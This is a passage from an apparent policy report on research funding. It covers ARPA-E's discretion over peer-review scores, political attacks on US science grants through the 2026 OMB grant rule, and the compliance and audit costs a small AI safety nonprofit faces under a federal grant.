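ARPA-E also answers to Congress, which modelled it on DARPA, the US defence research agency, and first funded it in 2009. Its program directors are technical experts who usually stay for three years, so they have little reason to build a career on safe choices. Each designs a program around a technical target. A 2010 program, for instance, had a target of $250 per kilowatt-hour or less for electric car batteries, when typical systems cost $800 to $1,200.

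At ARPA-E, outside experts score each full proposal from 1 to 5 on its impact, technical merit, team and management plan, and applicants may reply to the criticisms. The program director then recommends projects to the head of the agency, who nearly always agrees. Program directors may disregard the scores, but the agency still collects them, so researchers can see which projects a panel would have chosen instead.

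Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31 percent. They worked out which proposals each program would have funded if it had taken those with the highest average scores. For example, the battery program selected 9 of 74 proposals, so they compared its choices with the nine that had scored best. They called a project "promoted" if ARPA-E funded it even though its score was too low for it to be among the top-scoring proposals.

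Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent were promoted. Random selection would have produced about 69 percent, so directors gave the scores some weight. Each extra point in a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if directors had strictly followed the ranking.

Between proposals with the same average score, directors tended to favour the one whose reviewers disagreed more, though this result is not statistically significant when proposals with fewer than three reviews are left out. There is stronger evidence that a single enthusiastic reviewer raised a proposal's chances. Among proposals with the same top score, a lower bottom score made no clear difference.

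Goldstein and Kearney also tested 15 words in the reviewers' comments. Proposals that reviewers called creative did better than their scores alone would predict. The word appeared in only 2 percent of reviews, and one word in 15 may stand out by chance, though the result was strong. "Novel" appeared in 21 percent of reviews and made no difference. Directors often overruled reviewers, but there is little sign that they did so to favour proposals that reviewers considered novel.

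Interviews with nine current and former staff suggest other motives. Directors wanted several technical approaches to the same target, so that at least one might reach it. Each reviewer typically saw about six proposals and so could not judge the whole set. Directors also sometimes gave less weight to reviewers who were habitually harsh or who worked far from the topic.

The promoted projects did about as well as the others. Overall, 45 percent of the finished projects had led to a publication, 42 percent to a patent application, and 32 percent to some commercial progress, such as private investment. Promoted projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to lead to a publication, but the margin of error runs from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. They did worse in one comparison, where projects that ARPA-E promoted despite a low minimum score were 14 points less likely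 to lead to a patent application.

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that discretion brought more uncertain and creative ideas into the portfolio without significantly worsening short-term results. They found no short-term improvement either, including in highly cited papers. Their sample of 165 was probably too small to detect an effect as modest as the one Li and Agha found in their much larger NIH sample. The oldest projects were about six years old, but ARPA-E's aim of changing the country's energy system would take decades. They also couldn't observe what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved. Kearney is an investor at a firm that backs some ARPA-E-funded companies.

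### Owner and selection rule

The table below sorts the funders by who owns the money and how they choose what to fund. Three of them appear in later sections. ARIA is Britain's agency for high-risk research, the UK AI Security Institute is a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and the FTX Future Fund was a short-lived foundation funded by a cryptocurrency fortune.

| | Expert panel largely decides | Manager or donor can decide against or without a panel |
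|---|---|---|
| Public | NIH; European Research Council; most NSF grants, including its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program; the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | ARPA-E; DARPA; ARIA; NSF's exploratory grants |
| Private | HHMI | Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures; FTX Future Fund |

Some of these placements are debatable. NSF's officers may overrule reviewers on ordinary grants too, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that proposes reforms to science funding, groups NSF with DARPA and ARPA-E as agencies that have successfully let officers decide. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and the Alignment Project are co-funded calls, but a public body runs each.

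The Department of Energy, ARPA-E's parent, relies on review panels but lets its national laboratories choose some early-stage projects themselves, as the think tank IFP describes in *Lab-Directed R&D at the National Labs* (2025). IFP credits the scheme with early work that led to the Nobel-winning discovery of how the gene-editing system CRISPR works. Because this case study starts from a Nobel Prize, it cannot show how often such projects fail.

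HHMI and ARPA-E show that whether a funder is private or public does not by itself determine how much risk it takes. HHMI, a private funder, chooses by panel, but its panels judge people, and the terms of the appointment then give the researchers freedom. ARPA-E is a public agency whose directors regularly set aside review scores, though Congress helped by letting it hire outside the usual civil service rules. If a public agency avoids speculative alignment work, its use of public money cannot be the whole explanation. Its hiring rules and the length of its grants also matter, and politicians can change both.

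Neither model would be easy to apply to speculative alignment work, however. HHMI's jury looked for a high-impact paper that a candidate had published without a former supervisor, which presumes that specialists agree on which papers are high-impact. ARPA-E's directors can take a risk on an unpopular battery because its cost per kilowatt-hour can be measured. There is no comparable measure for a theory of how an AI agent could trust its successor.

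### Whether foundations take more risk

HHMI and Open Philanthropy are unusual foundations, so they are a poor guide to donors in general. Murray (2013), in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, estimated that philanthropy provides almost 30 percent of research funds at leading US universities. The figure depends on counting universities' own research spending as philanthropy, on the grounds that much of it comes from gifts and endowments.

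Murray sorted donors by whether they fund basic or applied research, and by whether they fill gaps or add to fields that already have plenty of money. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen filled a gap when he paid for a telescope array to search for signals from other civilisations, a project that had trouble keeping government support. The industrialist David Koch gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $100 million for cancer research, which was already among the best-funded fields. Murray found that science philanthropy leans strongly toward medical research close to practical use, where government and industry also spend heavily. By her account, even HHMI adds to a field that NIH already funds, because it pays for the same kind of basic biology, though on unusual terms.

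*Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) used the tax returns of US nonprofits to trace 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, to universities and research institutions between 2010 and 2019. About 69 percent of funders who gave to an institution gave to it again the next year, compared with 64 percent for grants specifically for research. Once a funder had supported an institution for seven years, the chance of another grant was nearly 90 percent, and the typical amount hardly changed.

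Donors also favored recipients in their own state, who received about 35 percent of grants, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected if location made no difference. Even 27 large foundations with a stated mission to advance science spent an average of 30 percent of their money in their home states.

Shekhtman and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this seemingly cautious pattern. Steady money may let researchers take risks and work on slow problems, much as an HHMI appointment does, or donors may simply keep doing what they did last year. Tax returns cannot show which is right because they record who received a grant but little about the work it paid for. Only 30 to 40 percent of donations to universities are specifically for research, and the rest goes to things like scholarships and buildings. Shekhtman and colleagues also did not measure how often federal agencies return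 to the same universities, so their figures cannot show that foundations are more likely than NIH to keep funding the same ones.

Conn, Cowhey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Science, Philanthropy, and American Leadership* that philanthropic funders are so numerous and varied that they make US research as a whole more tolerant of risk than it would be with government and business funding alone. This could be true even if each donor is cautious, because a researcher turned down by one foundation can try another. If 20 foundations each have a 5 percent chance of funding an odd idea, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will fund it is about 64 percent.

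The researcher's 64 percent chance assumes that the 20 foundations decide independently. If they formed four groups whose members always agreed, the chance would fall to about 19 percent. Shekhtman and colleagues found that two funders that share one recipient are 135 times more likely than a random pair to share another. In 2019, for example, 113 foundations gave to both Harvard and MIT. The overlap is in the institutions they fund, and foundations could still back different ideas within the same university.

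## Political attacks on research grants in the United States, from the Golden Fleece to the 2026 grant rules

Congress gave ARPA-E's managers the freedom to overrule reviewers, but politicians can also use their power over an agency to attack individual grants. Members of Congress have done so since the 1970s, mostly through ridicule. Since 2025 the White House has gone further by helping to pick active grants for cancellation and proposing a rule under which political appointees would check new awards before agencies make them.

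### Ridicule, then lists

From 1975 to 1988 Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, gave a monthly Golden Fleece award for what he considered a waste of public money. The first went to NSF for funding an $84,000 study of why people fall in love. Soon afterwards he gave one to the agencies that had paid the behavioural scientist Ronald Hutchinson about $500,000 to study aggression in animals, including what makes monkeys clench their jaws. NASA and the Navy were interested in the research because they wanted to know how people would cope with long confinement in space and under the sea.

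Hutchinson sued for defamation. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) the Supreme Court ruled that a senator's constitutional immunity covers speeches in Congress but not newsletters and press releases. It also held that receiving federal grants does not make a scientist a public figure, who would have to meet a higher standard to win. Proxmire settled for $10,000 and a public correction. The ruling gave scientists some protection against false statements about their work, but not against true descriptions that made it sound silly, and Congress could still cut their funding.

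Political attacks ended federal funding for one very speculative project, NASA's search for radio signals from other civilisations. Proxmire gave the plan a Golden Fleece in 1978 and persuaded Congress to drop its funding in 1981. The astronomer Carl Sagan talked him out of his opposition, but in 1993 Senator Richard Bryan got Congress to cancel the search, a year after it had begun. Private donors, including Paul Allen, then paid to continue part of it.

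In 2013 Senator Tom Coburn attached a condition to NSF's budget that barred it from funding political science unless its director certified that a project promoted national security or US economic interests. NSF cancelled a round of political science grants that summer, and Congress let the condition lapse in early 2014.

In October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz's staff published a report on 3,483 NSF grants, worth more than $2 billion, that they said promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist" ideas. They identified the grants largely by searching for keywords. ProPublica reporters found that the list included a study of the evolution of mint plants, apparently because its summary used the word "diversify" about species. Proxmire's staff had to find a project with a funny title, whereas a keyword search can cover every grant an agency makes and flag researchers for their vocabulary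 alone.

### The grants cancelled in 2025

NSF began cancelling active grants on April 18, 2025, saying that work on DEI or misinformation no longer matched its priorities. Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, counted 1,752 cancellations in April and May, though nobody else seems to have confirmed that figure. It counted 839 in NSF's directorate for science education and 320 in its social science directorate, which leaves at most 593, about a third, for every other field, including computer science.

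The official from the cost-cutting office who forwarded the White House's list of misinformation grants also had other lists. According to FedScoop, he used one from the Florida governor's office and recommended ending grants in programs that Congress had ordered NSF to run. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told a House committee that the White House was "not involved in which proposals get funding" at NSF. A White House spokesperson later said Kratsios had been speaking for his own office.

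NSF's legal basis was a clause in the Uniform Guidance that lets an agency end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The clause predates 2025, but agencies had seldom read it so broadly. Education Week's *The Future of Education Research* (2026) reports that staff at the Education Department's research institute, for example, could cancel an active project for poor performance, finances or reporting, but not solely because priorities had changed.

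Researchers, states and associations sued, with mixed results. A federal judge in California ordered NSF to restore grants to University of California researchers, including about 300 that it had suspended at UCLA. A judge in New York refused similar relief to 16 states, and a judge in Washington refused it to a group of associations. Much depended on which court could hear the case. In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in a dispute over NIH grants that claims to money under terminated grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award damages but generally cannot make an agency reinstate a project, so a researcher might win years later, after the project's staff had left.

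Katie Edwards, a professor of social work at the University of Michigan, lost six NIH grants in 2025, some for work on preventing teenage suicide. She joined a lawsuit in which a judge ordered NIH to restore 800 grants, and she got hers back (Michigan Public, *Michigan scientists concerned about proposed rule to politically control research funding*, 2026). In the meantime, the university paid to wind the work down safely, which few small nonprofits could afford to do.

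### Appointees above the reviewers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14332 on August 7, 2025. It requires each agency to name senior appointees who review calls for proposals and discretionary awards (those an agency may choose whether to make) before they are issued. The awards must advance the president's policy priorities where applicable. Peer reviewers' recommendations are only advisory, and the appointees may not routinely defer to them.

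NSF reviewers already had only an advisory role, so the order changes who can overrule them and on what grounds. ARPA-E's directors overrule reviewers mainly for technical reasons, whereas an appointee under the order asks whether the award fits the president's agenda. The order gives program officers no more freedom, and their unusual choices now need one more person's approval.

On May 29, 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes the Uniform Guidance, proposed writing the order into that guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), a neutral summary for members of Congress, describes the main changes. Agencies would have to align each program's goals with the administration's priorities. Appointees would check awards against agency priorities and "the national interest".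 An agency could suspend or end an award whenever it decided that doing so was in its own interest.

OMB also wants the text, which is currently labeled guidance, to have the force of a regulation. That would make the changes harder to reverse, because a new president can revoke an executive order in a day but usually needs a new round of public comment to undo a regulation. Other provisions would restrict spending on foreign collaborations and largely abolish fixed-amount awards, which don't require routine financial reports from grantees.

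### The administration's case for the rule

OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) argues that grant spending has grown much faster than oversight of it, and that officials who spend tax money must answer to the public for what it buys. Its examples of waste include DEI programs, risky experiments on pathogens, studies that other researchers could not replicate, and "AI-powered social media censorship tools". It points out that the government has long been able to end contracts for its own convenience. Since agencies can already end awards that no longer fit their priorities, OMB describes the new termination wording as mostly a clearer warning to recipients.

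Parts of the proposal would suit researchers of any politics. OMB encourages agencies to ask for short statements of interest before full applications when they expect many applicants, to make multi-year awards, and to spread money beyond the usual recipients. The general argument about accountability also has some merit, because voters cannot remove a review panel. The finding that NIH committees favour applicants who cite their members also shows that reviewers have interests of their own.

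The evidence for waste on the scale OMB describes is weaker. OMB cites the Senate committee's finding that by 2024 DEI and similar causes received 27 percent of NSF's new grants, up from 0.29 percent in 2021. That finding relied on a keyword count, which cannot separate a project about DEI from a physics project with a paragraph on recruiting women students. NSF asks every applicant to describe benefits to society, and in 2010 Congress listed wider participation in science among those benefits. OMB also seems to have misread the committee's report. OMB describes a sample of just over three thousand grants, of which a tenth, worth over $2 billion, were questionable. The questionable grants would then be worth more than $6 million each on average. Cruz's staff flagged roughly three thousand grants out of about 32,000.

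The comparison with contracts leaves out the value of unfinished work. If the government cancels a building contract, it can pay the builder for the walls already up and hire another to add the roof. A study designed to follow patients for five years may be worth almost nothing if it ends after two, even if the agency covers every cost up to that day.

Critics also doubt that the rule is legal. David Super, a law professor at Georgetown, told Talking Points Memo (*Congress May Actually Try to Put a (Temporary) Limit*) that the administration cannot add its own conditions to refuse money to people who meet the ones Congress set. OMB answers that Congress leaves agencies to design their programs and that the rule would apply only as far as each program's statute allows.

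### The response, and where the rule stands

OMB received at least 164,000 public comments on the proposal, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026), while Song (2026) reports nearly 500,000 in *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*. Physicists objected that the limits on foreign collaboration could have kept Americans out of discoveries like that of the Higgs boson. The American Council on Education (ACE) and more than 60 other associations asked OMB to withdraw the proposal, according to ACE's *ED, NSF Move to Implement Elements of Pending OMB Grant Proposal* (2026).

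The objections that mattered most came from Republicans. Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate's appropriations committee, wrote to OMB on July 6 that the rule could politicise grants and harm biomedical research. Her committee put a temporary ban on the rule into a bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government open. The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 on August 8, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026), the House passed it 370 to 48 on September 1, and Trump signed it the next day. The law bars OMB from finalising the rule, or a substantially similar one, through December 11, 2026.

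The administration then looked for ways around the ban. In September the White House considered an executive order that would have let appointees block individual NIH grants. Collins warned that this would defeat the purpose of the ban, and within days the White House was backing away, according to *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming*, a newsletter from the law firm Akin. The law also did not change the timetables for other agencies' own rules, as Lieberman (2026) pointed out in *Averting a Shutdown, Congress Punts Federal Spending Decisions to December*. In November, more than 100 organisations complained to Congress that the Education Department, NSF and others were copying the proposal. NSF dropped its version later that month.

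As of early December, the ban is due to expire within days. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that OMB has asked Congress for another stopgap budget through March 31, but Congress has not decided whether to extend the ban with it. Collins and two other senators were discussing longer protections for research grants in the autumn, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November's elections and that Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House appropriations committee from January, insists that any final budget block the rule.

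If the ban lapses, OMB still has to respond to the comments before it can finalize the rule, and it can expect a lawsuit. If Congress extends the ban, Executive Order 14332 and the clause on changed priorities that NSF used in 2025 both stay in force. Blocking the rule would therefore not restore grantmaking as it worked in 2024.

### What researchers do when they expect an attack

In 2003 a conservative lobbying group circulated a list of more than 150 researchers with NIH grants, many of whom studied sexual behaviour or drug use. NIH defended every grant and nobody lost funding. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later interviewed 30 of the affected researchers and surveyed 82, and reported the results in *The Chilling Effect* (2008). About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their proposals. A quarter had dropped whole topics, and four had moved to more secure jobs.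 About a tenth said the attack had strengthened their commitment to the work.

Kempner had no comparison group, so some of the researchers who dropped a topic might have done so anyway. People who felt harmed may also have been more likely to respond. The study is still striking because everyone in it had kept their funding, so any effect on their behaviour came from the threat alone.

Evidence from 2025 onward concerns a much harsher shock but bears less directly on the question. In a *Nature* reader poll in March 2025, about three-quarters of the more than 1,600 scientists who responded said they were considering leaving the United States. Respondents were self-selected, and the poll did not ask whether they had changed topics. In a comment on the Education Department's proposal, quoted in Education Week, the researcher Elizabeth Odders-White wrote that cancelling active projects "disincentivizes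 researchers from applying for funding at all", but this is one person's opinion. Nobody appears to have put Kempner's questions to the scientists whose grants NSF cancelled.

Some researchers now have a stronger reason to edit their proposals. According to *Don't Be Fooled*, an opinion piece in Truthout, a group of researchers sued NIH in September 2026, claiming that it screens applications and existing grants for 235 terms, including "gender". The court has not yet tested the claim. If it is true, applicants can avoid the screen by describing the same work in different words, which would make public records of awards a less reliable guide to what scientists are studying.

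Political cancellations can also push scientists toward safer methods, even when the cancellations have nothing to do with how risky the research is. In the example of a scientist with two grant terms, trying the new method first was slightly better when both terms were certain. If the second term goes ahead only with probability *q*, however well the first one went, the new method is worth 0.45 + 0.78*q* and the familiar one 0.60 + 0.60*q*. The familiar method is therefore better once the chance of cancellation passes one in six, because the gain from trying the new one comes in the second term.

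NSF's cancellations in 2025 probably fell short of that on average. If the agency makes 8,300 awards a year and each lasts three years, about 25,000 are active at any time, and the 1,752 cancelled grants were about 7 percent of them. The risk was much higher for researchers in science education. Long projects are more exposed than short ones. Every five-year grant spans a presidential election, and HHMI's scientists began to outperform their peers only in the fourth or fifth year.

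### Failure, ridicule and disfavoured topics

Hardly any of these attacks concerned a research project that had failed. Proxmire mocked scientists' research questions, Coburn restricted a discipline regardless of its results, and NSF chose which grants to cancel in 2025 by topic. Failure does cause political trouble when it is large and public. In 2011 Republicans attacked the Energy Department for months after the solar company Solyndra went bankrupt with a $535 million federal loan guarantee, but the guarantee was hundreds of times the size of a typical NSF grant. OMB's complaint about studies that do not replicate comes closest to an attack on failure, but it concerns research that had been reported as successful.

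Fear of Congress gives officials good reason to avoid projects that sound absurd in one sentence or belong to the other party's agenda, but little reason to avoid a battery that may not work. This helps explain how ARPA-E can take technical risks in public.

Speculative alignment work mostly faces the risk of ridicule. A grant to study how an AI agent could trust a more intelligent successor would be as easy to mock as the search for alien radio signals, and hard to defend for the same reason. NASA could have defended Hutchinson's monkey research by pointing to its relevance to astronauts, but a program officer defending the successor grant could only say that the work might matter a great deal if its assumptions about future AI are right.

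Alignment research could also become a disfavoured topic. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that runs a research consortium on AI, had removed the phrases "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with members. An applicant whose project tests existing models can avoid this kind of objection fairly easily by calling the work "reliability", but a theory about superhuman systems is hard to describe without mentioning them.

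No AI safety or alignment award is known to have been on Cruz's list or among the grants that NSF cancelled. The AI projects that politicians have singled out were tools for detecting misinformation, which those politicians regard as censorship. This is weak evidence that alignment is safe from attack, because NSF had made few AI safety or alignment awards by then, and a keyword search could have flagged one for a sentence about recruiting students without anyone noticing that it concerned AI safety.

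## What a federal grant costs a small AI safety group in compliance and audit

Every federal grant comes with rules on how the recipient may spend the money and how it must prove it followed them. Small nonprofits usually don't have the accountants and lawyers that universities employ to handle this work. If the work discourages small groups from applying, it could affect which alignment research gets public money, even if no official intends that.

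A hypothetical nonprofit with five staff studies how people could keep control of advanced AI systems. It wins a three-year, $800,000 NSF grant, or about $267,000 a year. That pays for roughly one researcher, some computing and a university collaboration, so donors still cover most of the payroll. The Uniform Guidance contains most of the rules the group must follow.

### Before the money arrives

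The group has to register on SAM.gov, the government's database of organisations that receive its money, and renew the registration every year. Registration is free but can take weeks, for example if the group's legal name does not match its tax records.

The agency then judges whether a new recipient can handle federal money. A 2024 version of NSF's *Information for Prospective New Awardees* requires a timekeeping system that can track, verify and certify the hours of everyone who does federally funded work. It also calls for a written policy on unallowable costs, which the government will not pay for and which include lobbying, fundraising and alcohol. An AI safety group that also campaigns for legislation would have to keep that spending strictly separate from its grant spending.

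An agency with doubts about a group can still make the award but reimburse costs only after the group has paid them. If the group claimed its costs every three months, it would have to cover about $67,000 at a time from its donors' money.

### What 15 percent buys

Overhead means expenses that a group cannot easily assign to one project, such as its accountant, its office and much of its director's time. Large universities negotiate an overhead rate with the government, often more than 50 percent of a project's eligible direct costs. A group with no negotiated rate can charge a standard rate. According to MIT's *De Minimis Rate for Subawards*, that rate is up to 15 percent for awards made since October 2024, except at NIH, which went back to 10 percent in April 2026.

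The 15 percent doesn't apply to every direct cost. If it did, about $104,000 of the $800,000 would be overhead, or some $35,000 a year. The *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards*, on the government's online regulations site, eCFR, excludes equipment, rent, payments to workshop participants and anything above the first $50,000 of a subaward (a share of the grant passed to another organisation). The group's budget might look like this:

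| | Three-year cost | Part that earns overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| Cloud computing | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Travel and supplies | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Subaward to a university | $110,000 | $50,000 |
| One server | $30,000 | $0 |
| Workshop participants' expenses | $20,000 | $0 |
| Overhead (15% of $600,000) | $90,000 | |
| Total | $800,000 | $600,000 |

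Overhead is now $30,000 a year, but would be about $21,000 at NIH's 10 percent rate if the total and the excluded items stayed the same. Equipment earns no overhead, and a computer counts as equipment only if it costs at least $10,000, or less if the group's own accounting policy sets a lower limit. Four workstations at $7,500 each would therefore normally add $4,500 in overhead, while the single server adds none.

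Suppose an outside accountant who knows federal grants charges $100 an hour and works five hours a week, for $26,000 a year. In the first year, a lawyer also spends 20 hours at $500 an hour reading the award terms and drafting the missing policies, which adds $10,000. The $36,000 total is more than the overhead, even by the more generous calculation, and the overhead is also supposed to help pay for the office and the director.

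The prices are assumptions. The group would need a bookkeeper even without the grant, so only part of the total is a cost of taking federal money. A group whose real overhead is higher can apply for its own rate, but it has to justify that rate from its accounts, which takes more of the accountant's time.

### Time, purchases and changes of plan

Suppose the group's researcher plans to spend 60 percent of the year on the federal project and the rest on a theory that donors pay for. Under the rule on pay, eCFR's *Compensation—personal services*, the group may charge the grant 60 percent of the salary as an interim estimate, but it must later check what the researcher did and correct the charge. The records must cover all the researcher's paid work, including the donor-funded part.

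Under the same rule, universities need not measure precisely, because teaching, research and administration are often "inextricably intermingled". Nonprofits get no such allowance, although an idea about AI agents may serve both of the researcher's projects equally well. The rule is less strict about salaries. Pay is reasonable if it matches what the group pays for similar work elsewhere in the organisation, so a group that already pays its donor-funded researchers well can charge the same salaries to a federal grant.

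The $30,000 server is above the limit for purchases without competition, generally $15,000 since October 2025, so the group has to collect price quotes and keep a record of its choice. With five staff, it must also assess the risk that a university will misspend its $110,000 subaward, monitor the work, and follow up on any relevant problems in the university's audit.

The group needs the agency's written permission to change the project's objective, and also if its lead researcher leaves or cuts their time on the project by a quarter. NSF encourages its grantees to follow unexpected leads, so a new proof technique should cause no trouble. But in a pre-paradigmatic field, a group could easily decide halfway through that its original question was the wrong one, and it would then have to write to the agency for permission.

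The group cannot put award money in a reserve for unforeseeable events. It can charge severance pay to the grant only if the law, an employment agreement or its own established policy requires it, so a group without a severance policy could have to pay a departing researcher from other funds if the grant is cancelled. It files a report every year and a final one within 120 days of the grant's end, then keeps its records for three more years.

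### The audit threshold

Many small groups probably worry most about the single audit, a yearly examination of an organisation's finances and its compliance with federal rules. The eCFR's *Audit requirements* sets the threshold at $1 million of federal money spent in one fiscal year. The hypothetical group spends about $267,000 a year from its $800,000 grant, so it would need four such grants at the same time to cross the threshold. It would stay below the threshold even if it spent the whole grant in one year.

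Above the threshold, the audit normally covers the organisation's entire operations, including donor-funded work, according to eCFR's *Standards and scope of audit*. Below it, the agency and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, can still inspect the group's records. If the group chooses to have an audit anyway, for example to reassure a cautious agency, it generally cannot charge the cost to the award, according to CustomsMobile's *Audit services*, a 2025 copy of the rule. Some groups need an ordinary financial audit regardless. California, for example, requires one from charities with at least $2 million in yearly revenue, excluding government grants.

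An auditor can treat undocumented spending as if it broke the rules, and the agency then decides whether the group must repay it. If the group lost three months of timesheets, about $40,000 of salary would be in question, which is more than a year's overhead. A small organisation with one person doing the paperwork is more likely to have such a gap and less able to repay the money.

### New certifications and the False Claims Act

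Since 2025, the larger financial risk has come from promises that grantees sign. Executive Order 14173, issued in January 2025, directed agencies to have grantees certify that they do not engage in prohibited DEI practices. According to National Law Review (2026), some of the new certifications cover everything an institution does, including work the grant does not fund. NSF also requires grantees to promise not to engage in a "discriminatory prohibited boycott", a term aimed at boycotts of Israel. In January 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs SAM.gov, proposed a government-wide certification on racial discrimination for recipients of federal aid. It had not finalized the proposal by September.

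The order makes these promises a condition of payment for the purposes of the False Claims Act. Under the act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money, which includes acting with reckless disregard for the truth, can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, an arrangement a federal appeals court upheld on September 1, 2026. In a 2012 case about an NIH training grant, another appeals court counted the whole grant as the loss. If a court did the same with the group's $800,000, the group could owe $2.4 million.

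So far the government has mostly pursued larger organizations. National Law Review describes settlements of $17 million and $21 million in 2026, both with federal contractors. The Justice Department has objected to practices such as mentoring programs restricted by race or sex, and has suggested that DEI commitments on an institution's website could be used as evidence. An AI safety group with no such programs could probably sign the certification with little risk. One that runs a fellowship for women in AI would want a lawyer's opinion first, and the answer may differ between courts. In August 2026 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down DEI certifications at the health and housing departments, but the ruling did not release NSF's grantees from theirs.

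Even if the group won a lawsuit, in most cases it could charge the government for no more than 80 percent of its legal costs, and it would generally have to wait until the case ended to be paid. Under that cap, a $200,000 defence would cost the group at least $40,000. Grantees must also promptly report credible evidence of their own violations, as National Law Review noted when OMB revised the Uniform Guidance in 2024.

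A group that sues the government over a cancelled grant cannot charge the cost to the award, and its chances depend on why the agency cancelled the grant. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal in the University of California researchers' case. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains that grantees who say the government punished their viewpoint can still sue in an ordinary federal court in the western states the case covers. Plain contract disputes still belong in the Court of Federal Claims.

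### What researchers and small nonprofits report

The best-known measurements of this burden come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of federal agencies and research institutions that works to reduce red tape. It surveyed scientists with federal grants in 2005, 2012 and 2018. On average, they reported spending 42 percent of their research time on administrative requirements in the first two surveys and 44 percent in the third. In *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, drew on these surveys and set out 53 options for reducing the burden.

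The 44 percent figure comes from scientists' own estimates and includes writing proposals and progress reports, which foundations also ask for, so it does not measure the cost of the Uniform Guidance. People who resent paperwork may have been more likely to answer. Most respondents worked at universities with grants offices, so the surveys are weak evidence about a nonprofit where researchers do that office's work themselves.

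No AI safety nonprofit appears to have published an account of what a federal grant cost it to run, or to have publicly turned one down because of the terms. Little is known partly because only groups that spend at least $1 million a year have to file their audits with a federal clearinghouse, and smaller ones leave no comparable record of their difficulties.

The closest public case is outside AI safety. The Python Software Foundation, a nonprofit with about 14 staff that maintains the programming language most AI researchers use, applied to NSF for $1.5 million to make Python's package library more secure. NSF recommended the project for funding, and the grant would have been the foundation's largest ever. The foundation withdrew in October 2025 because its board objected to a certification on DEI that covered all its activities, and to the possibility that NSF could take back money already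 spent. The foundation had an annual budget of about $5 million and could not have absorbed such a loss.

The foundation had accepted the ordinary paperwork and spent months on the application, but it would not make the required promise about the rest of its work. It had a particular reason to refuse, because supporting a diverse community of programmers is part of its mission. Many AI safety groups have no such aim in their charters and might sign.

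### The same sum from a foundation

Suppose the group gets the same $800,000 from a foundation like Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky said tended to give money without restrictions. The foundation checks that the group is a public charity, signs a short agreement, pays in one or a few instalments and usually asks for a yearly report. The group files the same tax return as before. It needs no timesheets, can buy the server from any shop, and can save $100,000 in case the next grant comes late. If its researcher drops the original question, a phone call to tell the foundation may be enough.

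A federal grant can help a small group remain a public charity, an advantage it may overlook. To keep that status, a nonprofit normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public or the government. Gifts from a single private donor count only up to 2 percent of total support, while government grants generally count in full. If the group's budget is $1.2 million a year, the NSF grant provides 22 of the 33 percentage points it needs. This may justify some paperwork for an alignment group that depends on one foundation.

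### Small groups and speculative work

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so the share of a grant it takes up depends more on the grant's size than on its subject. If the rules cost a group $25,000 a year, that is 25 percent of a $100,000 yearly grant, about 9 percent of the invented group's grant and 2.5 percent of a $1 million grant. A team testing the safety of drone software would pay the same fixed costs as a team working on a theory of AI agents, though the theorists might pay less overall because they buy little equipment and do not need to recruit human subjects.

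A few rules burden speculative work more. The requirement to get permission before changing objectives matters most to researchers who expect to change their minds, and timesheets are hardest to fill in honestly when two projects share the same ideas. Fixed-amount awards spare grantees routine financial reports but require measurable goals, so the drone team could qualify more easily than the theorists. Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Federal Assistance Regulations* (2026) reports that OMB's proposed rule would largely abolish these awards and restrict what grantees can charge to their grants for publications and conferences.

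Researchers can avoid most of the cost by working at a university, which already has the accountants, the negotiated rate and the yearly audit. A small group can also join a university's grant through a subaward. With the agency's approval, the university can pay the group a fixed amount of up to $500,000, which spares it much of the record-keeping, though the group must again produce results that someone can check. Compliance costs could therefore explain why few independent nonprofits hold federal grants, but they are a poor explanation for a lack of alignment theory among university applicants, who work under the same rules as their colleagues in every other field.

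## Open Philanthropy's review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016 to 2020

A small alignment group funded by foundations avoids most federal paperwork, but it still has to persuade a foundation that its ideas are worth funding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had to do this in 2016, the year Karnofsky published his case for hits-based giving. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year and reviewed its work at much greater length than NSF reviews an ordinary proposal. It then granted MIRI $500,000, but awarded it another $14 million over the next four years.

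### Logical uncertainty

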